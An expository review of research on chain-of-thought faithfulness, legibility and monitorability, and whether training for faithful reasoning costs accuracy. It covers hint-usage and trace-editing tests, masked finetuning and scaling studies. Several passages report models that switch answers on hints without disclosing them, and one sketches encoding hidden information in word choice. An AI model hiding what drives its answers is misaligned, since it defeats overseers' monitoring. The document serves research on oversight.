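# The faithfulness–accuracy tradeoff in chain-of-thought reasoning, and masked supervised finetuning as a way to keep accuracy

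## Faithful and legible reasoning, and how each is measured

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Many current models write out reasoning before they give their final answer. Researchers call this reasoning the chain of thought, or the *trace* for short. Writing a trace helps a model with problems that take several steps, and people can read the trace when they want to know why the model gave its answer. Safety researchers now value that second use. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes automated monitors that read traces and flag signs that a model is about to misbehave.

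A model can answer correctly while its trace is wrong about how it reached the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained a model on arithmetic problems that came with a hint. Three quarters of the hints in training were correct, so a model could get about 75% of the answers right by copying them. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only the final answer, taught the model to copy the hints. It followed wrong hints increasingly often as training went on, and its traces seldom mentioned the hint.

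Developers can train on the trace as well as the answer, but this has often lowered accuracy. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewarded two models for traces that other models could follow to the same answer. Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks fell by 3.2 percentage points for Qwen3-14B and by 2.2 for Phi-4-reasoning-plus. To recover the lost accuracy, the researchers added masked supervised finetuning, a separate training step that teaches the model the right answer while leaving its trace out of the loss.

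### Faithfulness, legibility and monitorability

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a trace reflects what determined the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use an older definition, in which a faithful explanation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Nobody can yet read that process from a model's internal computation, so every test of faithfulness is indirect. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth to compare a trace with.

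*Legibility* is how easily a reader, human or model, can follow and check the trace. It comes apart from faithfulness in both directions.

Suppose a user asks a model which planet has the shortest day, and it correctly answers Jupiter. When the user asks again and adds that they think it is Saturn, the model switches to Saturn and writes, "Gas giants spin quickly. Saturn is the least dense of them, and a less dense planet spins faster, so the answer is Saturn." This reasoning is easy to follow, but it is unfaithful because it omits the user's remark, which changed the answer.

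A trace can also be faithful but illegible. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample in which the question, in English, asks for the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4. The trace is one long German sentence that uses Pythagoras' theorem to get five. If changing the "four" in that sentence to "five" also changed the model's final answer, the model would be using the calculation, and the trace would be faithful at least in that respect. An English speaker who doesn't know German still couldn't check it, and it gets the lowest possible legibility score on the paper's scale.

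*Monitorability* is how well an overseer can predict or detect a model's behaviour by reading its trace. It depends on the overseer as well as the model, and it does not require full faithfulness. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, point out that a trace may give a monitor useful evidence even if it does not faithfully explain how the model reached its answer. For example, a trace that contains a plan to cheat on a test is useful evidence even if it omits other things. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect such evidence. On hard enough tasks, a model needs the trace as working memory because it can't carry out a long series of steps without writing some of them down. On easier tasks, it may still write its reasoning down out of habit, though an overseer can rely on habit much less than on necessity.

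### Does the trace disclose what changed the answer?

Fu and colleagues separate two kinds of faithfulness test. Disclosure tests change the prompt and check whether the trace mentions the change. Dependence tests change the trace and check whether the answer changes. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, its trace might mention every hint in the prompt but have no effect on its answer.

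*Hint usage* is a disclosure test. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic set the pattern for it in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), and Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated it on 12 open-weight models. The model first answers a multiple-choice question in its plain form. It then answers the same question with a hint towards one option, such as a professor's opinion, or a supposed answer key in the question's metadata. Young keeps only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option, and a classifier decides whether the trace acknowledges the hint. In general,

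hint usage = (changed answers whose output mentions the hint) ÷ (all changed answers).

Sivakumaran and colleagues, for example, gave an untrained Qwen3-14B 120 questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. The hint changed 60 answers, and the researchers report a hint usage of 56.7%, or 34 of those 60. The score excludes the other 60 questions because an unchanged answer doesn't show whether the hint had any influence.

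Important details differ from paper to paper. Young's hints always point to a wrong option, while Sivakumaran and colleagues use a prompt that names the right one. They also count any changed answer, even a switch to an option the hint did not name, and some answers will change through random sampling alone. To detect a mention of the hint, they search the trace for phrases such as "Hint", "You think" and "I agree". This search can find a mention but can't establish that the trace credits the hint with the change.

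Young's data show how far that choice can move the result. He ran two classifiers over the same 10,276 changed answers. The first used a keyword search, with a panel of three models for unclear cases, and found acknowledgement in 82.6% of the answers. The second, Claude Sonnet 4 instructed to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint, found it in 69.7%. For hints that cite a professor, the two figures were 97.3% and 53.9%. Young's rate for the model DeepSeek-R1, 74.8%, is also nearly double the 39% he quotes from Chen and colleagues. He attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader standard of acknowledgement. Hint-usage figures are therefore best compared within a single paper. Even then, a low figure is open to dispute because a hint can reshape the steps of a trace that never mentions it, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*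 (2025) illustrates.

Tests of monitorability often have a second model read the trace and report whether the added text influenced the outcome. Fu and colleagues found a gap in the usual score, which gives only the upper bound on the monitor's true detection rate for outcomes that the text caused. If the outcome of interest occurs in 80% of runs with the added text and 40% without it, the text caused at least half of the outcomes in the first group, and the rest might have happened anyway. A monitor that flags 60% of all the outcomes in that group might catch every one that the text caused, or its flags might fall mostly on the others. If *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the two rates, *R* is (*p*₁ − *p*₀)/*p*₁, and *t* is the share flagged, the true detection rate lies between (*t* + *R* − 1)/*R* and *t*/*R*, with both bounds kept within 0 and 1. Here *R* is 0.5, so the rate could be anything from 20%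 to 100%. The two bounds are equal when the outcome never occurs without the added text.

### Does the answer depend on the trace?

Lanham and colleagues devised the standard dependence tests. They used a 175-billion-parameter assistant model and eight multiple-choice tasks, sampling 100 traces for each question.

In *early answering*, the researchers cut the trace after each sentence and asked the model to answer from only the part before the cut. They then counted how often this answer matched the one the model gave after its complete trace. If the answers often match even when the trace is cut near the start, the later reasoning had little effect on the answer.

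In *adding mistakes*, another model rewrites one sentence of the trace so that it contains an error, and the model under test continues from there. In one question used by Lanham and colleagues, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the correct share is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. The other model changes the 24% in the trace to 20%. The model under test then calculates 6%, which is not among the options, and picks 4.67% instead of 7.2%, so the error affected its answer. Lanham and colleagues estimate that at least 80% of the inserted mistakes were plausible.

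Both tests yield a curve, with the share of the trace along the horizontal axis and the rate of agreement with the original answer up the vertical one. The *area over the curve*, or AOC, condenses it into one number. Take a model that already gives its final answer in 30, 40, 50, 70, 90 and 100% of cases after 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of the trace. Straight lines between these points divide the area underneath into five strips, each 0.2 wide:

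| Part of the trace | Agreement at its start and end | Average | Area of the strip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 0.30, 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 20–40% | 0.40, 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 40–60% | 0.50, 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| 60–80% | 0.70, 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 80–100% | 0.90, 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.19 |

The strips add up to 0.63. The whole square has an area of 1, so the AOC is 1 − 0.63 = 0.37. A model whose answer is fixed before it writes anything has an AOC of 0. A model cannot score near 1 on multiple-choice questions, because a guess sometimes matches the final answer by luck. With these six points and four options, a model that guessed at random until the last step would score about 0.68.

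Lanham and colleagues calculated an AOC for each trace length and averaged them, giving more weight to common lengths. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the averages were 0.44 for early answering and 0.52 for adding mistakes. On the easier half of ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, they were 0.02 and 0.07. The model could answer 96% of those science questions without a trace, so a trace could improve its accuracy only slightly.

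To compute their AOC, Sivakumaran and colleagues say they cut the trace at steps of 20% and plot accuracy, whereas Lanham and colleagues plot agreement with the model's own final answer. The two measures are the same only if the complete trace always leads to the right answer. The reported numbers don't quite fit this description, though. Untrained Qwen3-14B gets 31.3% of the BIG-Bench Extra Hard questions right. If accuracy never rises above that level at any cut, the AOC must be at least 0.687, but they report 0.580 for early answering. They may have rescaled the curve or measured agreement after all. Either way, it would be unwise to compare their AOC values with those of Lanham and colleagues.

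### Scoring legibility

Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind use a language model to judge legibility. They give this *autorater* the question, the trace, the answer and a written scale from 0 to 4. A trace scores 0 if it is gibberish or in a different language from the prompt, 2 if some parts make sense and others don't, and 4 if an ordinary reader can follow all of it unaided. They average the scores over many questions and divide by four to get a percentage, so one percentage point is only 0.04 points on the original scale.

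The autorater gives a second mark for *coverage*, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a reader would need to reach the answer. The German trace gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

Neither mark measures faithfulness. In another sample trace, the model correctly works out that the hypotenuse is 5, then rejects this, invokes a nonexistent "Newton's law of triangles", and ends the trace on 2.92, yet still gives 5 as its final answer. The trace gets full marks on both scales because the necessary steps are there and a reader can follow them.

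Emmons and colleagues use hard questions so that a model has to reason in writing, and they score only correct answers so that a trace isn't marked down because the model couldn't solve the problem. To check the autorater, they deliberately damaged good traces, for instance by encoding the text or translating it into an invented language, and legibility fell to between 0 and 50%. Undamaged traces from five leading models of 2025 all scored above 97%, which leaves little room to measure improvement. The choice of rater can also matter: Qwen3 235B's score fell from 97.3% to 93.6% when a smaller Gemini model was the rater. Sivakumaran and colleagues use the same prompt with a different rater, GPT-OSS 20B. Emmons and colleagues advise against training a model on these scores, since the model might learn to earn high scores without becoming any clearer.

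### SFT, GRPO and LoRA

*Supervised finetuning* (SFT) is further training on worked examples that each pair a prompt with a target text. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to each target token, given the prompt and the target tokens before it. The loss for one token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so a token with a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. The loss usually includes every target token. When Fu and colleagues finetune models to describe how a hint affected them, they include both the trace and the final answer in the loss, so the model learns to imitate a particular way of reasoning as well as its result.

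*Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), the reinforcement-learning method DeepSeek used for R1, needs no target text. The model generates several outputs for one prompt, a reward function scores each of them, and the method compares each score with the group's average. Suppose the model generates five outputs, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If two are correct, the average is 0.4. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct output an *advantage* of about +1.2 and each wrong one about −0.8. Training then makes every token in the correct outputs more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. This reinforces the reasoning trace before a correct answer whether or not the trace is faithful. If all five outputs earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Sivakumaran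 and colleagues use groups of five, with a small penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

*LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) determines which numbers the training changes, and it works with either kind of training. A language model consists mostly of large tables of numbers called weight matrices. LoRA leaves a matrix *W* unchanged and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product has the same shape as *W*. The model then computes with *W* plus a scaled copy of *BA*. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, full training adjusts 25 million numbers, while a LoRA adapter of rank 32, which Sivakumaran and colleagues used, adjusts 320,000, or about 1.3% of them. After training, one can permanently add the scaled product to *W*, and the merged model takes the same amount of computation to run as the original.

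### Three things called masking

*Masked supervised finetuning* computes the loss only on the answer tokens and masks out the trace tokens, so training does not push the model towards any particular wording of the trace. The model still reads the whole trace before it predicts the answer.

Other work on faithfulness uses "masking" to mean hiding part of the input. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) call their method "masked fine-tuning", which is easily confused with masked supervised finetuning. In half of each training batch, they replace a random share of the input tokens, anywhere from none to all, with a blank symbol so that a text classifier can handle missing words. A researcher can then blank out the words that an explanation marks as important and see whether performance drops, without the drop being merely a reaction to unfamiliar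 input. A loss mask, by contrast, leaves the reasoning trace fully visible to the model.

A mask can also apply to attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier tokens while it computes the next one. Blocking attention between two sets of tokens leaves both in the text but stops information from passing directly from one to the other. If the answer tokens can't attend to the prompt, the prompt can affect the answer only through the trace. This closes the *shortcut*, the route from prompt to answer that bypasses the trace. A loss mask leaves the shortcut open because the model can still attend to both the prompt and the trace when it predicts the answer.

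## Theoretical reasons why clearer reasoning can cost accuracy

### The best legible policy

A *policy* is a complete rule for responding to prompts, including what to write in the trace. Take every policy that a given model could learn, and keep only those that write legible traces. The most accurate policy in this smaller collection can't beat the most accurate one in the full collection, because the full collection contains every legible policy too. If Π is the full collection, Π_L is the legible part of it and acc(π) is the accuracy of policy π, then

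max acc(π) over Π_L ≤ max acc(π) over Π.

The same inequality holds for any restriction on the choice of policy, including a restriction to faithful policies, so it has nothing to do with legibility in particular. A legible policy can't be more accurate than the best policy overall, but it can be equally accurate. According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), an analysis of trade-offs in machine learning, interpretability and accuracy truly conflict only if none of the accurate models is interpretable. It is far from obvious that language models meet this condition. The leading models that Emmons and colleagues tested wrote highly legible traces for the hard questions they got right, though a less legible policy might have got more questions right.

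In practice, training doesn't find the best policy. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) studies classifiers that learn from a limited sample, and splits their error into two parts. The *approximation error* is the error of the best classifier in the set that training chooses from. The *estimation error* is the error added when training picks a different one, usually because chance patterns in the sample made it look better. Restricting the set to interpretable classifiers can never reduce the approximation error, but it can reduce the estimation error, because a smaller set offers fewer ways to fit chance patterns.

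Suppose the best unrestricted classifier is wrong 5% of the time and the best interpretable one 8%. If training on a small sample adds 7 percentage points to the unrestricted classifier's error but only 2 to the interpretable one's, the interpretable classifier is more accurate, with an error of 10% against 12%. With enough data, both increases shrink towards zero, and the unrestricted classifier becomes more accurate by about 3 points.

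Restriction can also hurt when the approximation error stays the same. Dziugaite and colleagues take an example from learning theory, in which the rule to learn has three alternatives, such as "approve the loan if (A and B) or (C and not D) or (E and F)". One can rewrite any such rule as a list of three-way conditions that must all hold. This one becomes eight conditions, including "A or C or E" and "A or C or F". Algorithms can learn the long form efficiently, even though 100 yes/no variables allow 8 million candidate conditions. The short form is easier to read and just as accurate, but no efficient algorithm can learn the problem and always return the short form, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

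These results cover yes/no classifiers and assume that someone has decided, without looking at the training sample, which ones are interpretable. Reinforcement learning on a language model instead rewards individual traces, and developers usually add a separate reward for legibility, which can conflict with the reward for correct answers. The theory shows that requiring interpretability can lower accuracy, raise it or leave it unchanged, but it isn't enough to predict which will happen in a given training run.

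### The older dispute about interpretable models

Researchers in explainable AI argued about the same trade-off before language models wrote reasoning traces. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a widely used survey by Arrieta and colleagues, assumes a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. But it explains this as a trade-off between how simple and how complete a system's account of its own workings is. That is different from losing accuracy, because an account can leave a lot out without making any prediction worse. The survey also repeats the advice to try standard interpretable models first and to use opaque ones only where their extra modelling power suits the problem.

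Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the strongest reply. She calls it a myth that the trade-off is necessary. She criticizes a widely copied figure from DARPA, the American defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling smoothly as explainability rises. The figure was not generated from data, and its axes have no units.

Rudin's own evidence comes from applied work. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. Larger gains came from interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how it had been generated. The most accurate models were sparse ones that the team built by repeating this process. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition whose organisers had asked for black boxes with explanations,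 interpretable models performed just as well. For predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again, three rules about age, sex and prior offences matched COMPAS, a commercial score with more than 130 inputs, on data from one Florida county. COMPAS is not a machine-learning model, which weakens the comparison, but Rudin adds that standard machine-learning tools do about equally well on the task.

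Rudin also gives a reason to expect such cases. The *Rashomon set* consists of all models whose accuracy is close to the best. When data are limited, many quite different models can fit them almost equally well, so this set is large and varied and probably contains a simple model. She makes clear that this is a conjecture about what is likely, and concedes that the simple model may be hard to find. Constrained problems are generally harder to solve, and people who know the subject well have to decide what would count as interpretable.

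Most of Rudin's cases involve tables with meaningful columns, such as a person's age or number of arrests. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a later survey of surveys, makes a similar distinction: complex models can be worth using when the function to learn is complex and there is enough data to learn it. Language models are closer to this situation. Rudin does, however, cite image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples and are about as accurate as the opaque networks they are based on.

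Her argument is also hard to apply to traces. In her interpretable models, the explanation is the computation itself, so it can't be unfaithful, whereas a trace comes from a network that remains opaque however clear the trace is. Her cases show that a model can be both accurate and understandable, but not that training a network to produce clear traces will produce such a model.

Experiments on the internals of language models have had mixed results. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the researchers passed the activity of some layers through components that re-express it as a small number of active features. Benchmark performance fell slightly with Gemma-2-2B, fell less with the larger Gemma-2-9B, and rose with a model based on LLaMA.

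Kenny and Shah (2024), in *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability Will Likely Result In A Performance Trade-Off*, argue that requiring interpretability will likely reduce performance. They built a language model that has to classify texts through human-defined features, so that a regulator could see and control what it relies on. These features are only a subset of what an unrestricted model can use, so the restricted model loses anything useful outside them. Classification performance fell from 68.68% to 60.75% in one comparison and from 84.16% to 77.41% in another, an average of 7.34 percentage points. The drop is best read as the effect of limiting a model to a fixed set of features, which is much more restrictive than asking for a clear reasoning trace, since a trace can mention anything that words can express.

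### What the trace leaves out

If developers close the shortcut, for example by stopping the answer tokens from attending to the prompt, then by the data-processing inequality the answer can't contain more information about the prompt than the trace does.

A courier might charge four prices, depending on whether a parcel is domestic or international and whether delivery is standard or express. All four combinations are equally common. Finding the price takes two yes/no facts, or two bits. The prompt contains both, but the model writes only "The parcel is going abroad, so the foreign rates apply" in its reasoning trace. If the model can still read the prompt when it answers, it can be right 100% of the time. If it can read only the trace, it must guess between two prices and will be right 50% of the time. Each further missing bit would halve its accuracy again.

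Adding "by express" to the trace restores accuracy to 100% and makes the trace more useful to a reader. Accuracy fell because the trace was incomplete, and the shortcut had hidden that omission until it was closed. Accuracy would stay lower only if the model could use something that it can't write down in readable form, perhaps because the trace has a length limit or because the model recognises a pattern without going through steps it could report.

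A model could also keep its accuracy by encoding information in its choice of words. For example, it might write "abroad" for express parcels and "overseas" for standard ones. The trace would then carry both bits and the answer would depend on it completely, but a reader couldn't tell how the model had chosen between the two prices. Forcing information through the trace therefore makes the answer depend on the trace without making the trace legible. If a developer also rewards legibility, the two requirements together reduce accuracy only to the extent that readable text can't carry what the answer needs.

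*Concept-based models*, which make predictions through human-understandable concepts, face the same problem. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) reports that strong pressure towards interpretable concepts lowers performance, especially when the concepts are unlabeled. Some designers have added a "side-channel" that, like the shortcut, connects the input directly to the output. This improves performance, but researchers have not yet established how it affects interpretability.

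Closing the shortcut can raise accuracy when the information it carries is less reliable than the model's own calculation. Suppose a model would solve 90% of a set of problems by its own calculation, and each prompt includes a hint that is right 75% of the time. If the model always copies the hint, its accuracy is 75%. Closing the shortcut, so that the hint can no longer determine the answer, raises accuracy to 90%. If the model copies the hint on a random share *s* of the problems, its accuracy is 90 − 15*s* per cent, so copying 40% of the time gives 84%, and closing the shortcut gains 6 points.

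This doesn't contradict the inequality for the best policies, because copying every hint wasn't the best policy. Suppose the model always solves 80% of the problems and is right half the time on the other 20%, so its accuracy is again 90%. If it can tell which problems are hard and copies the hint only on those, and the hints are just as reliable there, it gets 80% plus three quarters of 20%, or 95%. Closing the shortcut would now lower accuracy by 5 points. Whether closing it helps or hurts therefore depends on how well the model uses the hints.

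Training encourages a model to copy the hint instead of calculating the answer. Copying earns a reward on three quarters of the problems from the start of training, while calculating earns one only after the model has learned to do it. The model in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* learned to copy hints that were correct three quarters of the time.

### How training produces unfaithful traces

Two sets of experiments have followed this process in small models that researchers trained from scratch. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, used chains of arithmetic with a single reasoning step, of the form

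*a* × *b* − *c* → *d* − *c* → *o*.

The part before the first arrow is the prompt, the middle is the trace, and *o* is the answer. All results are remainders after division by 97. In "2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96", the answer is 96 because 18 − 19 = −1 and −1 + 97 = 96. The researchers trained three-layer transformers, the standard kind of network behind language models, on 2 million such chains. They damaged some chains by replacing *a* or *b* in the prompt, or *d* in the trace, with a random number, but always kept the answer to the undamaged problem.

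This makes one route to the answer more reliable than the other. If 1% of the prompts and 10% of the traces contain a random number, a model that calculates from the prompt will be right about 99% of the time, and one that calculates from the trace about 90%. To see which route a model used, Wang and colleagues put a random number into its trace and checked whether its preferred answer changed.

When the traces in the training data had little noise, the answer followed the trace. Above a threshold that depended on how noisy the prompts were, the models switched sharply to calculating the answer from the prompt and ignored the trace. Without any noise, both routes always lead to the right answer, so the loss doesn't favour the trace, but the models still learned to use it. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards simple rules, because getting the answer from the trace takes one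 operation and getting it from the prompt takes two. When they made the prompts harder, with three operations, the models kept using the trace at higher levels of trace noise. In this setting, faithful reasoning did not reduce accuracy and was easier to learn than calculating from the prompt.

When traces were noisier than prompts, the models went through several stages during training. With noise in 1% of prompts and 10% of traces, a model first learned the format, then answered from the trace. Later it became very uncertain whenever the prompt and trace disagreed, and finally it answered from the prompt. With 10% noise in both, it remained uncertain when they disagreed. With noise in 10% of prompts and 1% of traces, it never learned to ignore the trace.

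Forcing the first of these models to answer from the trace would lower its accuracy by about 9 percentage points on chains like those in its training data. The drop comes from the bad traces, so better traces would remove it. Even a model trained on the noisy traces could avoid most of the errors by always writing the most probable number, since the right *d* is still far more likely than any particular wrong one. Masked supervised finetuning could also reward a model for ignoring the trace, if the trace in the context points to a wrong answer and the training target is the right one.

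Wang and colleagues also tried to show that shortcuts make matters worse, but their evidence is unconvincing. They changed the task to (*a* − *b*) × *c* → *d* × *c* → *o*, sometimes with a plus in place of the minus, used remainders after division by 38, and treated *c* = 0, 2 or 19 as shortcuts that make an answer of 0 likely. They report that altering the trace changed the answer *more* often on these questions. By their own definition that means less skipping, yet they conclude that there was more. The test is also a poor one here, because if the three values are equally common, a model that followed its trace perfectly would still keep the same answer about half the time. When *c* is 0, the answer is 0 whatever *d* is, and when *c* is 19, the answer depends only on whether *d* is odd or even.

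Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, used a larger network of 12 layers and trained it for up to 200,000 steps on facts about 1,000 invented entities. One copy learned to give only the answer, and another learned to write a correct trace first. Both learned the basic facts about every entity, but they saw worked questions about only 90% of them. The questions in the test concerned the remaining 10%:

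| Task | Answer accuracy with a trace | Answer accuracy without a trace | Accuracy of the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the highest or lowest of three | 96% | 91% | 95% |
| Sort three | 92% | 18% | 99% |
| Follow a chain of two relations | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Find the one entity that meets two conditions | 1% | 0% | 93% |

Learning to write a trace helped greatly with sorting and chains of relations. This supports the view that a trace serves as working memory, but the comparison is between a trace and no trace, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a model would lose if its existing trace became more faithful. In the last row, the model usually listed the right candidates for each condition but failed to find the one they had in common. So a trace can contain all the information the answer requires and still leave a step the model can't perform.

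Pengmei and colleagues measured unfaithfulness as the share of questions with a right answer but a wrong trace. On the comparison and sorting tasks, this share was near zero early in training, when the model could not yet do the tasks, then rose, and finally fell back to zero. On harder versions of the tasks, it rose higher and took longer to fall. The researchers interpret the unfaithfulness as a temporary phase in which the model has found a shortcut. Some of it may be luck, since a model that guesses among three entities will be right a third of the time whatever its trace contains. But luck can't explain why unfaithfulness grew with the number of entities, because guesses succeed less often when there are more to choose from.

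The two studies lead to opposite advice about how long to train. Pengmei and colleagues suggest training for longer so that traces and answers become consistent, while Wang and colleagues warn that long training may teach a model to skip its trace. The most likely explanation is that the traces differed in quality, since Pengmei and colleagues trained only on correct ones, whereas the models that learned to skip had traces less reliable than their prompts. The studies also measured different things. A model whose answers and traces are both correct would show no gap on Pengmei and colleagues' measure, even if it ignored every trace it wrote. Neither study used natural language or reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how far their results apply to large reasoning models.

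## Comparisons of existing models: do more accurate ones reason less faithfully?

### Model size and dependence on the trace

If faithfulness and accuracy conflict, more accurate models might depend less on their traces. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found this pattern among larger models. They compared assistant models from one family, with 810 million to 175 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). Running all their tests at every size would have taken too much computing, so they used a simpler version of early answering that measures how often a model gives the same answer with and without a trace.

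On seven of the eight multiple-choice tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On six of them it also changed its answer more often than the smaller models did, so dependence on the trace first rose with size and then fell. Lanham and colleagues suspect that the models below 13 billion couldn't use a trace, since writing one improved their accuracy little or not at all. The largest models could often answer without one. Addition problems allowed a cleaner test because the researchers could set the difficulty by choosing how many numbers to add, from two to sixteen. Larger models changed their answers less often, and at any given size, models changed them less often on easier problems. Lanham and colleagues concluded that people who need faithful reasoning may have to use a less capable model than the best available.

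This trade-off applies to choosing between models and may not carry over to training. In their own figures for the 175-billion-parameter model, the correlation between accuracy and early-answering AOC across the eight tasks is about −0.88. The model depended less on its trace on tasks where it was more accurate. Because it had the same weights on every task, a trade-off in training can't explain this pattern. The tasks differed in how much the model needed a trace. Larger models find the same questions easier, so a comparison across model sizes may only show the same effect. To test whether training a model to reason more faithfully lowers its accuracy, an experiment has to train the same model in two ways and test both versions on the same questions.

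### How accuracy gets into the score

*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) repeated the comparison on the same eight benchmarks with three families of open models: Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion parameters), Pythia DPO (70 million to 2.8 billion), and FLAN-T5 with the related FLAN-UL2 (77 million to 20 billion).

The initial results seemed to fit the earlier pattern. Larger Llama 2 models more often gave the same answer with and without a reasoning trace. For the Pythia models, the rate of same answers followed a V-shaped curve as model size increased, as Lanham and colleagues had found, but the lowest point was at 1 billion parameters instead of 13 billion.

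The left side of that V is misleading. Only the Llama 2 models and FLAN-UL2 beat random guessing on every benchmark. The small Pythia models tended to favour particular answer letters. A model that always picks A gives the same answer with and without a trace, so it looks completely unfaithful even though the score doesn't measure anything about its reasoning.

To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the answer options, asked each question again without a reasoning trace, and measured how often the model picked the same letter as before. They divided the original score by this share. The V-shaped curve for the Pythia models became much shallower, while the trend for Llama 2 remained.

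Bentham and colleagues then compared the scores with accuracy. Before the correction, a straight line through the data accounted for 2.5% of the variation (R² = 0.025). After the correction, the line accounted for 74%, and the models that looked least faithful were the most accurate. The researchers take this as a reason to doubt the score, and they reject the idea that a more accurate model is automatically less faithful.

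A simple calculation shows how strong their objection is. Imagine four models that ignore their traces completely, answering questions with four options and with the right answer equally often at each letter:

| Model | Accuracy | Same answer with and without a trace | Same letter after shuffling | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 25% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Guesses at random | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1.0 |
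| Knows 60% of the answers, guesses the rest | 70% | 70% | 25% | 2.8 |
| Knows every answer | 100% | 100% | 25% | 4.0 |

A model that knows the answer picks the right option even when its letter changes, so it repeats its old letter only when that option happens not to move. All four models make equally little use of their traces, but the corrected score ranks them by accuracy. We would therefore expect the score to correlate strongly with accuracy even if dependence on the trace never varied. The Llama 2 trend survives, but this is weak evidence for the same reason, since larger models are usually more accurate.

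The uncorrected score has a similar problem when accuracy is high. If a model answers a share *a* of the questions correctly without a trace and a share *b* correctly with one, its two answers must agree on at least *a* + *b* − 1 of the questions. The 175-billion-parameter model got 96% of the easier ARC questions right without a trace and 96% with one, so at least 92% of its answers had to stay the same, and the trace could have changed at most 8% however the model reasoned.

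None of this makes Lanham and colleagues' finding false. A model that can answer directly does need its trace less, and an overseer should know that. But this doesn't make the trace a false account. As Lanham and colleagues acknowledge, reasoning written after the answer is settled can still be faithful.

### A task that needs the trace

The multiple-choice benchmarks mix questions that need written steps with questions that don't. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, used a task that models fail without written steps. The letters A to D start in four boxes, and the model has to track them through 2 to 24 swaps, writing out the full arrangement after each one.

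Because every correct arrangement is known, Xin could replace one with a wrong but possible arrangement and see what the model did next. Suppose the letters start as ABCD and the first step swaps boxes 1 and 2, giving BACD. Xin might change this to CABD. If the next step swaps boxes 3 and 4, a model that relies on the trace writes CADB, and a model that goes back to the original problem writes BADC.

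Xin ran this test on 25 open-weight models of up to 14 billion parameters. These are the results for six of them:

| Model | Steps all correct up to the edit point, in an unedited run | Followed the edit | Returned to the true arrangement | Other wrong or unreadable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | 15% | 7% | 3% | 90% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 23% | 18% | 3% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 85% | 73% | 2% | 25% |
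| Qwen3-1.7B | 93% | 85% | 1% | 13% |
| Qwen3-4B | 96% | 91% | 2% | 7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Here the more accurate models follow their traces more. Across all 25 models, the correlation between getting the steps right and following the edit is 0.99. Without written steps, every capable model performed at chance on problems with four or more swaps, averaging 4.1% accuracy, compared with 4.2% for guessing among the 24 possible arrangements. With only two swaps, accuracy without steps rose from 9% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 58% for the largest. Xin expects models to depend less on short traces as they learn to do such problems internally, which would fit the results of Lanham and colleagues.

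The correlation between accuracy and dependence is therefore negative on tasks where stronger models can skip the written steps and positive on tasks where they can't. We can't infer much from either correlation about what would happen if a developer trained one of these models to be more faithful.

Xin also claims that larger models rely on their traces more even when correctness is held equal. To test this, Xin looked only at problems where the model had solved the steps before the edit correctly. Among the 12 models that got at least half of the unedited steps right, the rate of following the edit still rose with size (a rank correlation of 0.80). But this control doesn't cover the steps after the edit. To count as following the edit, a model must also carry out all the remaining swaps without a mistake, and larger models make fewer mistakes. Among the models for which Xin gives the figure,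 none returned to the true arrangement in more than 6% of cases. Most likely, models of every size worked from the written arrangement, and the larger ones carried out the remaining swaps more accurately.

The evidence is also narrow. Xin switched off Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model writes a long trace before its reply, and the task allows little besides a list of arrangements.

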